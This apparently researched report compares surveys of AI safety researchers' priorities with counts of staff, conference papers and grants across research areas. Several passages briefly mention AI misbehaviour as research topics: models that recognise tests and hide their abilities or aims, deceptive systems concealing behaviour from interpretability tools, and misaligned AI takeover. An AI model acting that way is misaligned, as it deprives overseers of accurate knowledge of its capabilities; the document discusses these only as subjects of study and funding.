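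A donor might reasonably prefer such an area to one that everyone considers fairly good. If the five enthusiasts are right, the money would do a lot of good, and a small grant might be enough to find out. The donor can't use the average score to make this decision, because the average would be the same if nearly everyone had answered 3.

Four of the ten most disputed areas are in hardware and infrastructure security. At most seven people rated each one, probably the same people each time, so one or two sceptics could account for the disagreement on all four.

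### What the two-year, $10 million frame leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues chose the sum and the deadline to suit funders who must decide soon. They acknowledge that this puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, but it is unclear how much of theory's low ranking this disadvantage explains.

The deadline applies only to the tractability question, so one can recalculate the scores as if theoretical areas were as tractable as the top-ranked area (4.25). Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements, would rise from 54th to 19th. Embedded agency, the study of how a system can reason about a world that includes it, would rise from 59th to 28th. But the lowest-ranked area, a branch of deep-learning theory, would rise only from 76th to about 71st, because raters also scored its importance at just 2. The short deadline may therefore explain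 much of safety theory's low ranking, but hardly any of deep-learning theory's.

The importance question also has limits. Its threshold for severe harm is so low that research can get full marks if it could prevent a single deadly cyberattack. Research that matters only if AI systems try to take over can also get full marks, but only from people who take that possibility seriously.

The two questions also don't match, because the first is about solving an area's core problems completely and the second is about making measurable progress. Suppose $10 million would let researchers solve one area's core problems but get only 1% of the way in another. If that 1% were measurable and seemed significant to the raters, they could honestly give both areas a 5 for tractability.

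Agreement ratings don't measure how much respondents expect research to reduce the risk. Someone could strongly agree that two areas would significantly reduce the risk while expecting one to reduce it by 5% and the other by 50%. Multiplying the average ratings therefore doesn't estimate how much good $10 million would do, and a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the benefit of a score of 10. To estimate the benefit, a survey would have to ask how much of the risk the money would remove.

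### Specialists judging their own fields

Respondents rated only areas they knew. They could judge the difficulties of those areas better than outsiders could, but a different group rated each area, and some groups may be more generous than others.

If evaluation researchers tended to rate their own work half a point higher than other specialists would on both questions, correcting for this would lower the score for finding hidden abilities from 18.6 to about 14.5, and its rank from sixth to 31st. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking future respondents to state their speciality so that such a bias can be detected. If everyone also rated the same few areas, the results would show whether some groups give higher marks in general.

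Enthusiasm for one's own field can't explain all of the results. None of the six areas of safety theory ranked higher than 45th, even though the ten to twelve people who rated each one had chosen safety theory as a category they knew. Its low ranking therefore can't be due only to practical researchers' low opinion of theory.

O'Brien and colleagues find it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. But one would expect this from people rating their own fields, since few researchers stay in an area they consider both unimportant and hopeless.

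The choice of specialists also determined which areas got a score. Every area of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy had too few raters to get one. So did tests of whether AI can automate AI research, and methods for preventing a few people from gaining too much power through AI. The last two subjects have become prominent since the survey. Respondents also suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list.

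### The earlier picture from AE Studio

In the 2024 AE Studio survey, about 125 alignment researchers rated broad groups of research directions from "very unpromising" to "very promising". The question didn't mention a budget or a deadline. Berg and colleagues report this order, from most to least promising:

1. evaluations and interpretability
2. changing how models behave with fairly ordinary methods, for example to remove deception or make their goals more reliable
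3. getting AI systems to solve the alignment problem
4. theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (making systems that accept correction)

MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, found a similar order among its applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024. This is some confirmation, but these people probably overlapped with AE Studio's respondents, because some of those respondents named MATS as an employer and both groups came from the same small community.

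AE Studio's respondents and O'Brien and colleagues' specialists both rated evaluations highly and theory low, but their results for interpretability differed. It was a joint favourite in 2024, while in the later survey its seven areas ranged from 13th to 60th. The lowest of these was feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that represent particular ideas or carry out particular steps, and it was also the second most disputed area. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this doesn't show that researchers had lost enthusiasm for interpretability. A researcher could find it promising as a whole and still doubt one of its main methods.

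Respondents to AE Studio's survey generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. But they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be.

The survey also asked respondents to predict the community's answers. They predicted its ratings of research directions well but wrongly thought that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. In a parallel AE Studio survey, about 250 effective altruists overestimated how promising others in their community considered work on AI risk. The alignment researchers' accuracy suggests that they knew which directions were popular. It doesn't show that those directions were the best, since people who read the same forum can know each other's opinions and share the same mistakes.

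Berg and colleagues say they favour neglected approaches, most of which would belong in the unpopular theory group. They call the preference for evaluations and interpretability a "local optimum", meaning that it is better than similar choices but not the best overall. They suspect that researchers like this work because it brings quick, measurable and prestigious results. They think a field that isn't on track should try more approaches.

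The respondents' doubts about coverage support that conclusion better than their doubts about whether the field is on track. Someone who thinks the field is behind might want many more people working on evaluations, or might want more time, and more than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

Specialists in the later survey rated evaluations high on both importance and tractability. This is some evidence against the suspicion, which the earlier survey did not test, that evaluations are popular only because progress is easy to measure. If that were the only reason, specialists should have rated them low on importance. However, many of the specialists were probably judging their own work.

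### Other ways to set priorities

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks policy and research priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness, instead of multiplying the two. It draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and specialists in AI, security and government, and on a workshop held to rank the priorities. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first for importance, and a shared library of security guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Sharing information about security incidents ranked high on both lists, in second and sixth place.

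Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, and O'Brien and colleagues' specialists also gave it a high importance score. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* notes that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The same problem pushed security down the 2025 ranking, but it is easier to see with two lists.

Irregular, a security company that sells simulated attacks on AI systems, helped to design the study and employs three of its authors. Developing standards for such attacks came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose the conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked whether the method could favour the authors' businesses. Even so, the high ranking for these standards would be more convincing if a group with no commercial interest had also found it.

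A different approach is to negotiate a list that everyone can accept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of rival AI companies in the United States and China. It draws on the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities, and went through several rounds of revision based on comments from a steering committee and participants in a May 2026 conference.

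The document covers four broad areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their release, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. Resilience is a separate area for the first time this year because misuse and accidents have become more common. The document groups its priorities under headings such as biological security, child safety and loss of control, and gives no scores or ranks.

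A negotiated list can cover subjects that too few survey respondents know about. It can also explain what is holding an area back, which a score for promise cannot. For image-based abuse of children, for example, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards, which more research money would do little to fix.

The two methods produced some similar results. On loss of control, the contributors call for evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test and hides its abilities or aims. The specialists surveyed in 2025 gave similar work one of their best-supported high ratings.

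When a list is negotiated, adding a priority is easier than rejecting one. Contributors from dozens of organisations can accept each other's favourite subjects, so an area that a third of them consider useless may appear beside one that everyone supports. A government can use such a list to check its research programme for gaps, but a donor with $10 million still has to choose between the items. The 2025 survey gives the donor some help by showing where specialists agreed and where they were split.

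## Where do people in the field want extra resources to go?

The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues compared areas of technical research. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked more broadly whether the community working on existential risks should, "on the current margin", put more or less into each category of danger. The 59 respondents answered on a five-point scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They most wanted more work on stopping people from seizing power with AI, and were divided about work on the risk of AI systems seizing power for themselves.

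| Area | Aim of the work | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | Stop people from using AI to take lasting control, for example through a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures | Make the long-run future good, beyond just avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | Stop AI systems from taking control in pursuit of their own goals | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more work on human takeover. The negative average score for misaligned AI takeover is much less robust than that result. The answers add up to −8, so the average would have been zero if four people had said "more" instead of "less".

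A few respondents gave reasons. One considered human takeover an important threat that might also be easier to explain to politicians and the public. Another wanted the community to focus less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. The same respondent thought those agencies were a likely source of authoritarian rule, so others would have to work on that risk.

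*Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), based on a memo for another meeting, had already urged effective altruists to expand well beyond traditional AI safety into neglected subjects. These included the concentration of power in human hands and the welfare of AI systems.

The overall score for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14, but opinions depended on when respondents expected AGI. Those whose date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. The median date was 2033, so the first group included at most 29 of the 59 respondents.

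Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may doubt that companies and governments will take misalignment seriously in time, while someone who expects it in 2040 can hope they will, and may prefer to spend the community's money on problems nobody else will work on. Attendees also disagreed in their summit memos about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in models trained with reinforcement learning, which gives them a reason to want fewer resources for misalignment whatever their timelines. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

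### A large danger can be the wrong place for the next person

The same 59 people gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, but didn't want more work on misaligned AI. These answers can be consistent because the resource question was about one more person or dollar, which usually achieves less in an area that already has many.

Suppose a respondent's 25% consists of 15 percentage points for misaligned AI takeover, 5 for people seizing power with AI and 5 for everything else. The respondent believes that 600 people work on misalignment and 30 on human takeover, and that doubling the staff in either area would remove a tenth of its danger. Another 600 people working on misalignment would then remove 1.5 points of risk, and another 30 working on human takeover would remove 0.5 points. Per person, that is:

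misalignment: 1.5 ÷ 600 = 0.0025 points

human takeover: 0.5 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.017 points

An extra person does nearly seven times as much good working on human takeover as on misalignment, even though misalignment is three times as dangerous. If only 90 people worked on misalignment, an extra person would do equal good in either area. The summit's scores therefore depend partly on how many people the respondents think already work in each area, and those estimates could be wrong.

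At least one attendee thought all the areas were extremely important and deserved much more support, and so answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected.

The example shows why someone would send the next person elsewhere, but not quite why they would want *less* work on misalignment, since an extra person there still does some good. Taking people away makes sense only if they would do more good in another area, and the question didn't make clear whether adding resources to one area meant taking them from another.

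### Does more for one area mean less for another?

In the forum discussion of the results, a critic said the negative score was unsurprising because the question was confusing. The critic guessed that some attendees had voted for more resources for every area, while others had assumed a fixed total, so that wanting more for one area meant wanting less for another.

Two people with identical views could then give opposite answers. Suppose the community spends $100 million a year, and Ana and Ben agree on how to divide any budget: 45% for misaligned AI takeover, 25% for human takeover, 15% for better futures and 15% for bioterrorism. Ana assumes the budget will double, but Ben assumes it will stay the same.

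| Area | Spending now | Ana's ideal | Ana's answer | Ben's ideal | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | $60m | $90m | More | $45m | Less |
| Human takeover | $10m | $50m | More | $25m | More |
| Better futures | $10m | $30m | More | $15m | More |
| Bioterrorism | $20m | $30m | More | $15m | Less |
| Total | $100m | $200m | | $100m | |

If half the attendees had answered like Ana and half like Ben, misaligned AI takeover would have scored zero, even though everyone agreed about it. A score near zero can mean that people are content with current spending, that they disagree, or that they read the question differently.

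The ranking of the areas is more reliable than the sign of any score. Assuming a fixed total lowers a respondent's score for every area, but gives them no reason to favor work on misalignment over work on human takeover. Ana and Ben both want work on human takeover to grow by a larger factor. The gap of 0.92 points between the two areas is therefore better evidence of what attendees wanted than the score of −0.14. The split by timeline should also hold, unless people who expect AGI later were more likely to assume a fixed total.

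"Resources" is also ambiguous, since it can mean money or people. In their memos, the attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was shorter of talented people than of money. A respondent thinking of money might see little use in giving more to an area with no one to hire, while one thinking of people might see the same area as the most urgent.

A future survey could avoid most of these problems by asking each respondent to divide a hypothetical $100 million of new money among the areas, with current spending unchanged. A separate question could cover whether they would move any existing money. Ana and Ben would then give the same answers as each other on both questions, because neither would have to guess the size of the budget.

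### Advocacy ahead of technical research

The organisers also asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. The 58 people who answered could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%, or about nine people.

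Because people could choose at most three sub-fields, 15% is a higher share for technical research than it looks. Even if everyone had used all three choices, the average sub-field would have got only 21%, and technical research was three votes short of that. The other 85% may also have wanted technical research to grow, but they thought up to three other kinds of work needed a big increase more.

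Respondents who ranked technical research low may still consider misaligned AI the greatest danger. They might choose advocacy because they think companies won't use the safety methods that researchers have already found. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, who has come to think that about 40 known measures, none of which seems hard, would probably remove much of the misalignment problem. He has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies will have time or be willing to carry out.

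The essay cites the summit survey and argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research. It counts roughly 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, and estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. It also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who tentatively put the risk of AI takeover at about 45% if companies make little effort on safety, and about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction in risk.

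The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. The count of researchers and advocates doesn't show that the balance is wrong, because the right ratio depends on what each additional person would achieve. The summit's results also only partly support the argument, because "Policy and governance" includes research on laws and agreements as well as efforts to get them adopted.

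Advocacy could also do harm, such as by making AI safety a partisan cause or locking in bad rules. The essay responds that AI policy is already partisan and the rules already flawed, but both could get worse. Persuasion is also slow. The essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that policymakers need to hear the case many times from different people. That is a good reason to want more advocates, but it also means each one may achieve little.

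Attendees gave other reasons for looking beyond technical research. One wanted to prepare society to respond as well as possible if a smaller AI disaster happened. Another wanted to recruit experienced people who could start and run organisations. This respondent thought it was fine that most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the AI companies, but not enough. A third wanted much more work on slowing or pausing AI, which was not one of the listed categories of danger. This person conceded that a pause would be hard to achieve, but thought that every plan for continuing at full speed looked fragile.

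### The 2026 polls on alignment controversies

Polls held in the summer of 2026 included a resource question that avoided the problem of the fixed total. In July, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, posted 15 statements on the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers rated their agreement from −5 to +5, casting 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. A panel of 14 named researchers had already answered 14 of the statements privately.

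One statement in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) was that "at the margin" work on s-risks is more important than work on existential risks. S-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, such as a future in which vast numbers of sentient computer programs live in misery. Voters were told that the statement was about where the next dollar would be best spent, not about which area mattered more overall, so they could answer without knowing the size of the whole budget.

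The average score was −1.2 in the open vote, against the statement, and +1.2 among the panellists, in favour. The two groups differed more on this statement than on any other, and the panellists also disagreed most with each other about it (a standard deviation of 3.2). If the panellists had been a random sample of alignment researchers, the margin of error on their average would have been nearly two points either way.

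The 14 were not a random sample. Howie Lempel, a forum reader, pointed out that about five of them seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted that anyone would describe nearly half of core alignment researchers that way. If those seven had averaged +3, the other seven would have averaged −0.6, which is negative, like the result of the open vote.

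CaML accepted the criticism but thought it useful to include people who had considered the subject deeply. Near the top, the forum version of its results now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks. The LessWrong version, *What is the alignment community thinking*, omits that description and mentions the panel's probable bias only in a list of caveats near the end. A reader who stops halfway could easily mistake +1.2 for the opinion of alignment researchers in general.

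The two groups did agree that work on s-risks was not going well. In the open vote, only three of 73 people agreed that it was making good progress and on track. This doesn't settle where money should go, because poor progress could be a reason to fund the field so that it can catch up, or a sign that nobody knows how to spend the money usefully. Several comments were closer to the second view, mentioning a lack of clear feedback and workable research directions.

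The groups also differed on interpretability. In the open vote, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine a model's inner workings. The panel was close to neutral, averaging +0.4. One panellist thought systems would manage this only if developers trained hard against the tools or gave AI systems a lot of control over training, perhaps of their own successors. Another expected an arms race between the tools and the systems.

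The panel's interest in animals and suffering is a less obvious explanation for this difference, since it has little to do with how well interpretability tools work. But the panel's average is imprecise, because it comes from only 14 people whose scores varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.6). The size of the gap is also unclear, because one result is a share of voters and the other is an average score. And someone who expects AI systems to evade today's tools might want to spend less on interpretability, or more to build better tools.

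Unclear wording was a problem here too. Voters were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspects that those who agreed were comparing the amount of work with how much is morally at stake, while those who disagreed were comparing it with how much most people care. Both groups could be right. One reader objected that their answers to many statements could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer considerably after learning from the organisers' comment that they had meant something else.

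Asking people to compare only two kinds of work can hide what they want most. In June, the group had run a separate round of polls, reported in Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026). One poll asked whether people agreed that researchers underrate aligning AI to specific values relative to work on control. A voter who mildly disagreed explained that both were valuable compared with more popular lines of research. This person's vote counted slightly against work on values, although they might have been glad to see more of it.

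## Where does safety research effort actually go?

Whether an area needs more effort depends partly on how much it already gets. Nobody keeps official figures, but several people have counted the field's staff, papers or grants. Interpretability is large by both staff and paper counts, while agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions in idealised agents, is small. Most other areas can look large or small depending on the measure.

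### Staff, one label per organisation

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 had been 300 and 100. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess.

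He also put each organisation in a single category. The 66 technical groups that were still active add up as follows:

| Category | Full-time staff | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 190 | Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30), MATS (20), Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40), Goodfire (29), Transluce (15) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
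| Safety of language models | 82 | OpenAI (15), three university groups (10 each) |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | David Krueger's group (15), Center for Human-Compatible AI (10) |
| AI security | 21 | Realm Labs (6), Palisade Research (6) |
| Control | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's group (8) |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | PIBBSS (5), ACS (5) |
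| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| Everything else | 20 | Epoch AI (5) |
| Total | 604 | |

McAleese gives the same figure, 604, in his text. The total of 645 printed under his table is a mistake, because the rows add up to 629, including 25 people at three groups he lists as closed in 2024.

Giving each organisation a single label affects the counts most when the organisation is large. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly guide to the field, lists 13 safety-related teams at the company, only one of which is the interpretability team. If only ten of the 40 worked on interpretability, the category would have 92 people, fewer than evaluations. But half of the evaluations staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also researches control and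 debate between AI systems, so these numbers don't show which of the two areas is larger.

The miscellaneous category is the largest, and it includes several well-known agendas that its name doesn't indicate. McAleese put scalable oversight there, along with research on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its own rules. The category also includes MATS, which trains researchers for every other area.

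The company figures are probably too low. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30, and another was surprised that the figures for DeepMind and Anthropic were so small. McAleese counted 15 safety staff at OpenAI, but Arb Research names 17 people under OpenAI's safety work and describes them as only "some names". McAleese acknowledged that he might be underestimating the number of safety staff at the companies, and that many employees work on safety only part of the time.

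A third commenter noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years. In 2022 he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he estimated that there were more than 100 that year. The commenter reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, the true number today may be 1.5 to 2 times his current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and changed his method. The new method assigns each organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010.

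This shortcut overstates the field's size in its early years, so his estimate of 21% annual growth is probably too low. The count is also becoming outdated. FAR.AI, which has 15 people in the table, planned to grow to more than 30 researchers within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

The non-technical rows add up to 489 people, with 223 in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy and the rest in forecasting and smaller categories. Fifty of the governance staff work at the European AI Office. These labels are loose too, since the "research" total includes 15 people at the funder Open Philanthropy.

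### Papers at three machine-learning conferences

A 2026 project measured safety research effort by counting papers. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, excluding work on fairness and ordinary reliability, and assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects. These subjects include adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them), red-teaming (attacking models to find harmful behaviour) and safeguards (filters that block harmful requests and answers).

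| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
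| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Four smaller subjects | 18 | 1% |

Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979, not yet counting NeurIPS). The sharpest rise was from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024. About nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals in the table mostly describe the last three years. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

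Most of this growth came from people outside the organisations that specialise in safety. The project searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a link in about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text it could get. The share was 16% in 2026 (150 of 954 papers), compared with about a third for all earlier years together. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, too few to change this conclusion. McAleese's list of safety organisations and this list of papers therefore describe largely different groups of people. For example, the staff count leaves out a university professor who publishes papers on jailbreaks but has never called herself a safety researcher.

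Which organisation publishes the most depends on how papers are counted. MATS led 48 of the papers, the Canadian institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. If we count every paper with at least one author from an organisation, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often join papers that someone else leads.

Counting conference papers understates the work in some areas because researchers there publish elsewhere. The three conferences accepted nine papers on control in eight years, while Arb Research lists 22 works on control from a single year, many of them blog posts and preprints. The number of evaluation papers is low partly because companies often report the results of dangerous-capability tests in the documents that accompany a new model. Arb Research notes that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in such documents. The classification also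 did not score papers by how much they bear on existential risk, so a narrow paper on fooling an image classifier may count as much as one on detecting a deceptive model.

The definition of safety matters even more than the choice of subjects. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted 11,829 articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. These were 21% of its total, which must have been about 56,000. The conference project found 585 for the same years. ETO searched English-language articles in general rather than just three conferences, which explains some of the difference, but its definition must also be far broader. ETO attributes 646 articles to Carnegie Mellon University alone, more than the conference project found worldwide.

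### Grants, with totals but no areas

No major donor or AI company appears to have published its 2025 or 2026 safety spending by research area. Donors do publish totals, which have grown very fast. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the field's largest donor, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

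A single grant can now exceed the funding for an entire research area. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is nearly as much as it gave the whole field in 2024. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which employed ten of the 11 people in McAleese's control category. Control might therefore rank among the larger areas by funding, although it ranks near the bottom by conference papers. But the grant pays for all of Redwood's work, and Coefficient Giving has been encouraging the organisations it funds to spend more on computing power and salaries, so an increase in funding need not bring a proportional increase in researchers.

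Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that together expected to give about $1.9 billion in 2026, over half of it from Coefficient Giving. The funders with a figure for 2025 gave about $570 million that year. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are guesses. Even Coefficient Giving's 2025 total is uncertain. Coefficient Giving reported $351 million, while Manifund counted $409 million from two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, which cover a somewhat different range of work and omit some grants, including the one to Resolution.

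*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29.4 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.2 million to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. The fund is financed mainly by the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. The author arrived at these figures by looking at the website of each of the 89 organisations that the fund had recommended. The AI total is not broken down further, so it does not show how much went to interpretability, advocacy or other work.

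Dividing the money further by research area is hard because many grants fund an organisation as a whole. A separate 2026 tally of 79 grants and government programmes assigned about $1 million to interpretability and about $97 million to evaluations, but the difference has more to do with how the tally sorted the money than with the research. Roughly two-thirds of the evaluations money was the budgets of official bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which also do other work. The interpretability figure left out the $50 million that venture capitalists had invested in the interpretability company Goodfire and anything Anthropic spends on its own team.

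The largest gap in the data is companies' spending on their own safety research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a shared fund of more than $10 million, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund makes grants, so its size can't be used to estimate the companies' internal budgets. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, but it doesn't split that share by research agenda or collect funding figures.

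### A map of the agendas

Arb Research's review is more useful for learning what kinds of work exist than for measuring how much of each there is. It sorts about 800 links from the year to November 2025 into roughly 70 agendas. For most agendas, it explains how the work is supposed to help, names some of the people involved and some critics, and gives a rough number of staff. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, then asked 50 safety researchers for a quick check.

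Many of the agendas do not appear in the other counts. In "inoculation prompting", for example, researchers instruct a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it learns to treat the misbehaviour as following an instruction and is less likely to behave badly in general. Another small group wants to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and check other systems' plans without pursuing goals of its own. A third group, with an estimated one to five people, studies how the human brain produces social instincts, in the hope of giving AI systems something similar.

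At the other extreme, Arb Research counts more than 500 people as working, "in some sense", on improving models by repeatedly correcting what they produce. Most of them work at AI companies, on teams that turn newly trained models into products. That is nearly as many people as McAleese counts in the whole technical field. His count can include few of them, since it has only 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Whether the field has about 600 technical staff or well over 1,000 depends largely on whether making a chatbot polite and obedient counts as safety research. That is hard to decide because the same methods might or might not work on systems that could take over the world.

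The staff ranges for different agendas can't be added up because many people appear under more than one. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, appears under five interpretability agendas. The ranges are also very wide. Control has between 5 and 50 people, so even its size relative to other small areas is uncertain.

A list built from public work also has gaps. Arb Research deliberately leaves out policy, misuse and the security of data centres, and acknowledges that it misses private documents and unpublished company research. Conjecture and two other organisations were active during the year but had published no technical safety work that the team knew of. Arb Research also says that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning questions clear enough that someone can already write a paper about them. An agenda that produces a paper every few months therefore looks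 busier than one whose researchers spend years trying to work out what the question is. The review lists 44 works on sparse coding, a popular interpretability method, and six on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents that about three people work on, though the theorists may well have published more per person.

A commenter pointed out that the listing's entry on AE Studio's research linked to three real works but gave them false titles, which a language model had apparently made up. The team has since replaced the titles.

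### How the ranking depends on the measure

The table below ranks seven areas by three measures. Evaluations, which specialists rated highly in 2025, have almost as many staff as interpretability in McAleese's count but only a twelfth as many conference papers. Alignment training has no category in his count, but it ranks third in papers and first in staff by Arb Research's estimate. Control is joint third in one column and last in another.

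The measures also cover different periods and define the research areas differently. For example, the papers column counts only dangerous-capability tests as evaluations. The Arb Research figures are for the largest single agenda in each area, because adding agendas together would count some people twice. The table leaves out funding because nobody has reliably divided it by area.

| Area | Staff in McAleese's 2025 count | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Staff on the largest agenda, Arb Research, 2025 |
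|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1st (122) | 1st (657) | Joint 2nd (100–200) |
| Evaluations | 2nd (100) | 4th (55) | Joint 2nd (100 or more) |
| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | No category | 2nd (584) | Joint 2nd (100 or more) |
| Alignment training | No category | 3rd (457) | 1st (more than 500) |
| Control | Joint 3rd (11) | 7th (9) | 5th (5–50) |
| Multi-agent safety | Joint 3rd (11) | 5th (45) | 6th (10–15) |
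| Agent foundations | 5th (8) | 6th (27) | 7th (1–10) |

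## Can the survey results be matched to where the effort goes?

Safety researchers mostly work on what they consider promising, judging by staff numbers, but judging by conference papers, they neglect some of the research that specialists rate highest. The table compares two rankings of research with two counts of effort. The 2024 ranking, from Berg and colleagues, covers four broad groups of research directions, and the 2025 ranking, from O'Brien and colleagues, covers 76 areas. The staff numbers come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the papers are those that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026.

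| Area | 2024 ranking (four groups) | 2025 ranking (76 areas) | Staff | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Top group | Seven areas, 13th to 60th | 122 | 657 |
| Evaluations | Top group | 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 6th, among others | 100 | 55 |
| Training models to behave well | Second group | Seven areas, 27th to 67th | 82 | 457 |
| Multi-agent safety | No group | All areas in the top 30 | 11 | 45 |
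| Theory | Bottom group | Six areas, 45th to 72nd | 13 | 27 |

Interpretability and evaluations ranked highest in the 2024 survey, and 222 of the 604 technical staff work on them. Theory ranked last, and 13 staff work on it. In the 2025 survey, evaluations and multi-agent safety ranked above most interpretability topics, yet the conferences accepted 12 times as many papers on interpretability as on evaluations, and 15 times as many as on multi-agent safety.

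### Changing one thing at a time

These two comparisons use different surveys as well as different measures. If we pair the 2024 ranking with papers instead of staff, interpretability still looks well supplied but evaluations don't. If we pair the 2025 ranking with staff, evaluations no longer look neglected, because they have nearly as many people as interpretability.

Only theory and multi-agent safety look the same by either measure of effort, and each receives little. Both groups of respondents rated theory low, but the specialists rated multi-agent safety highly.

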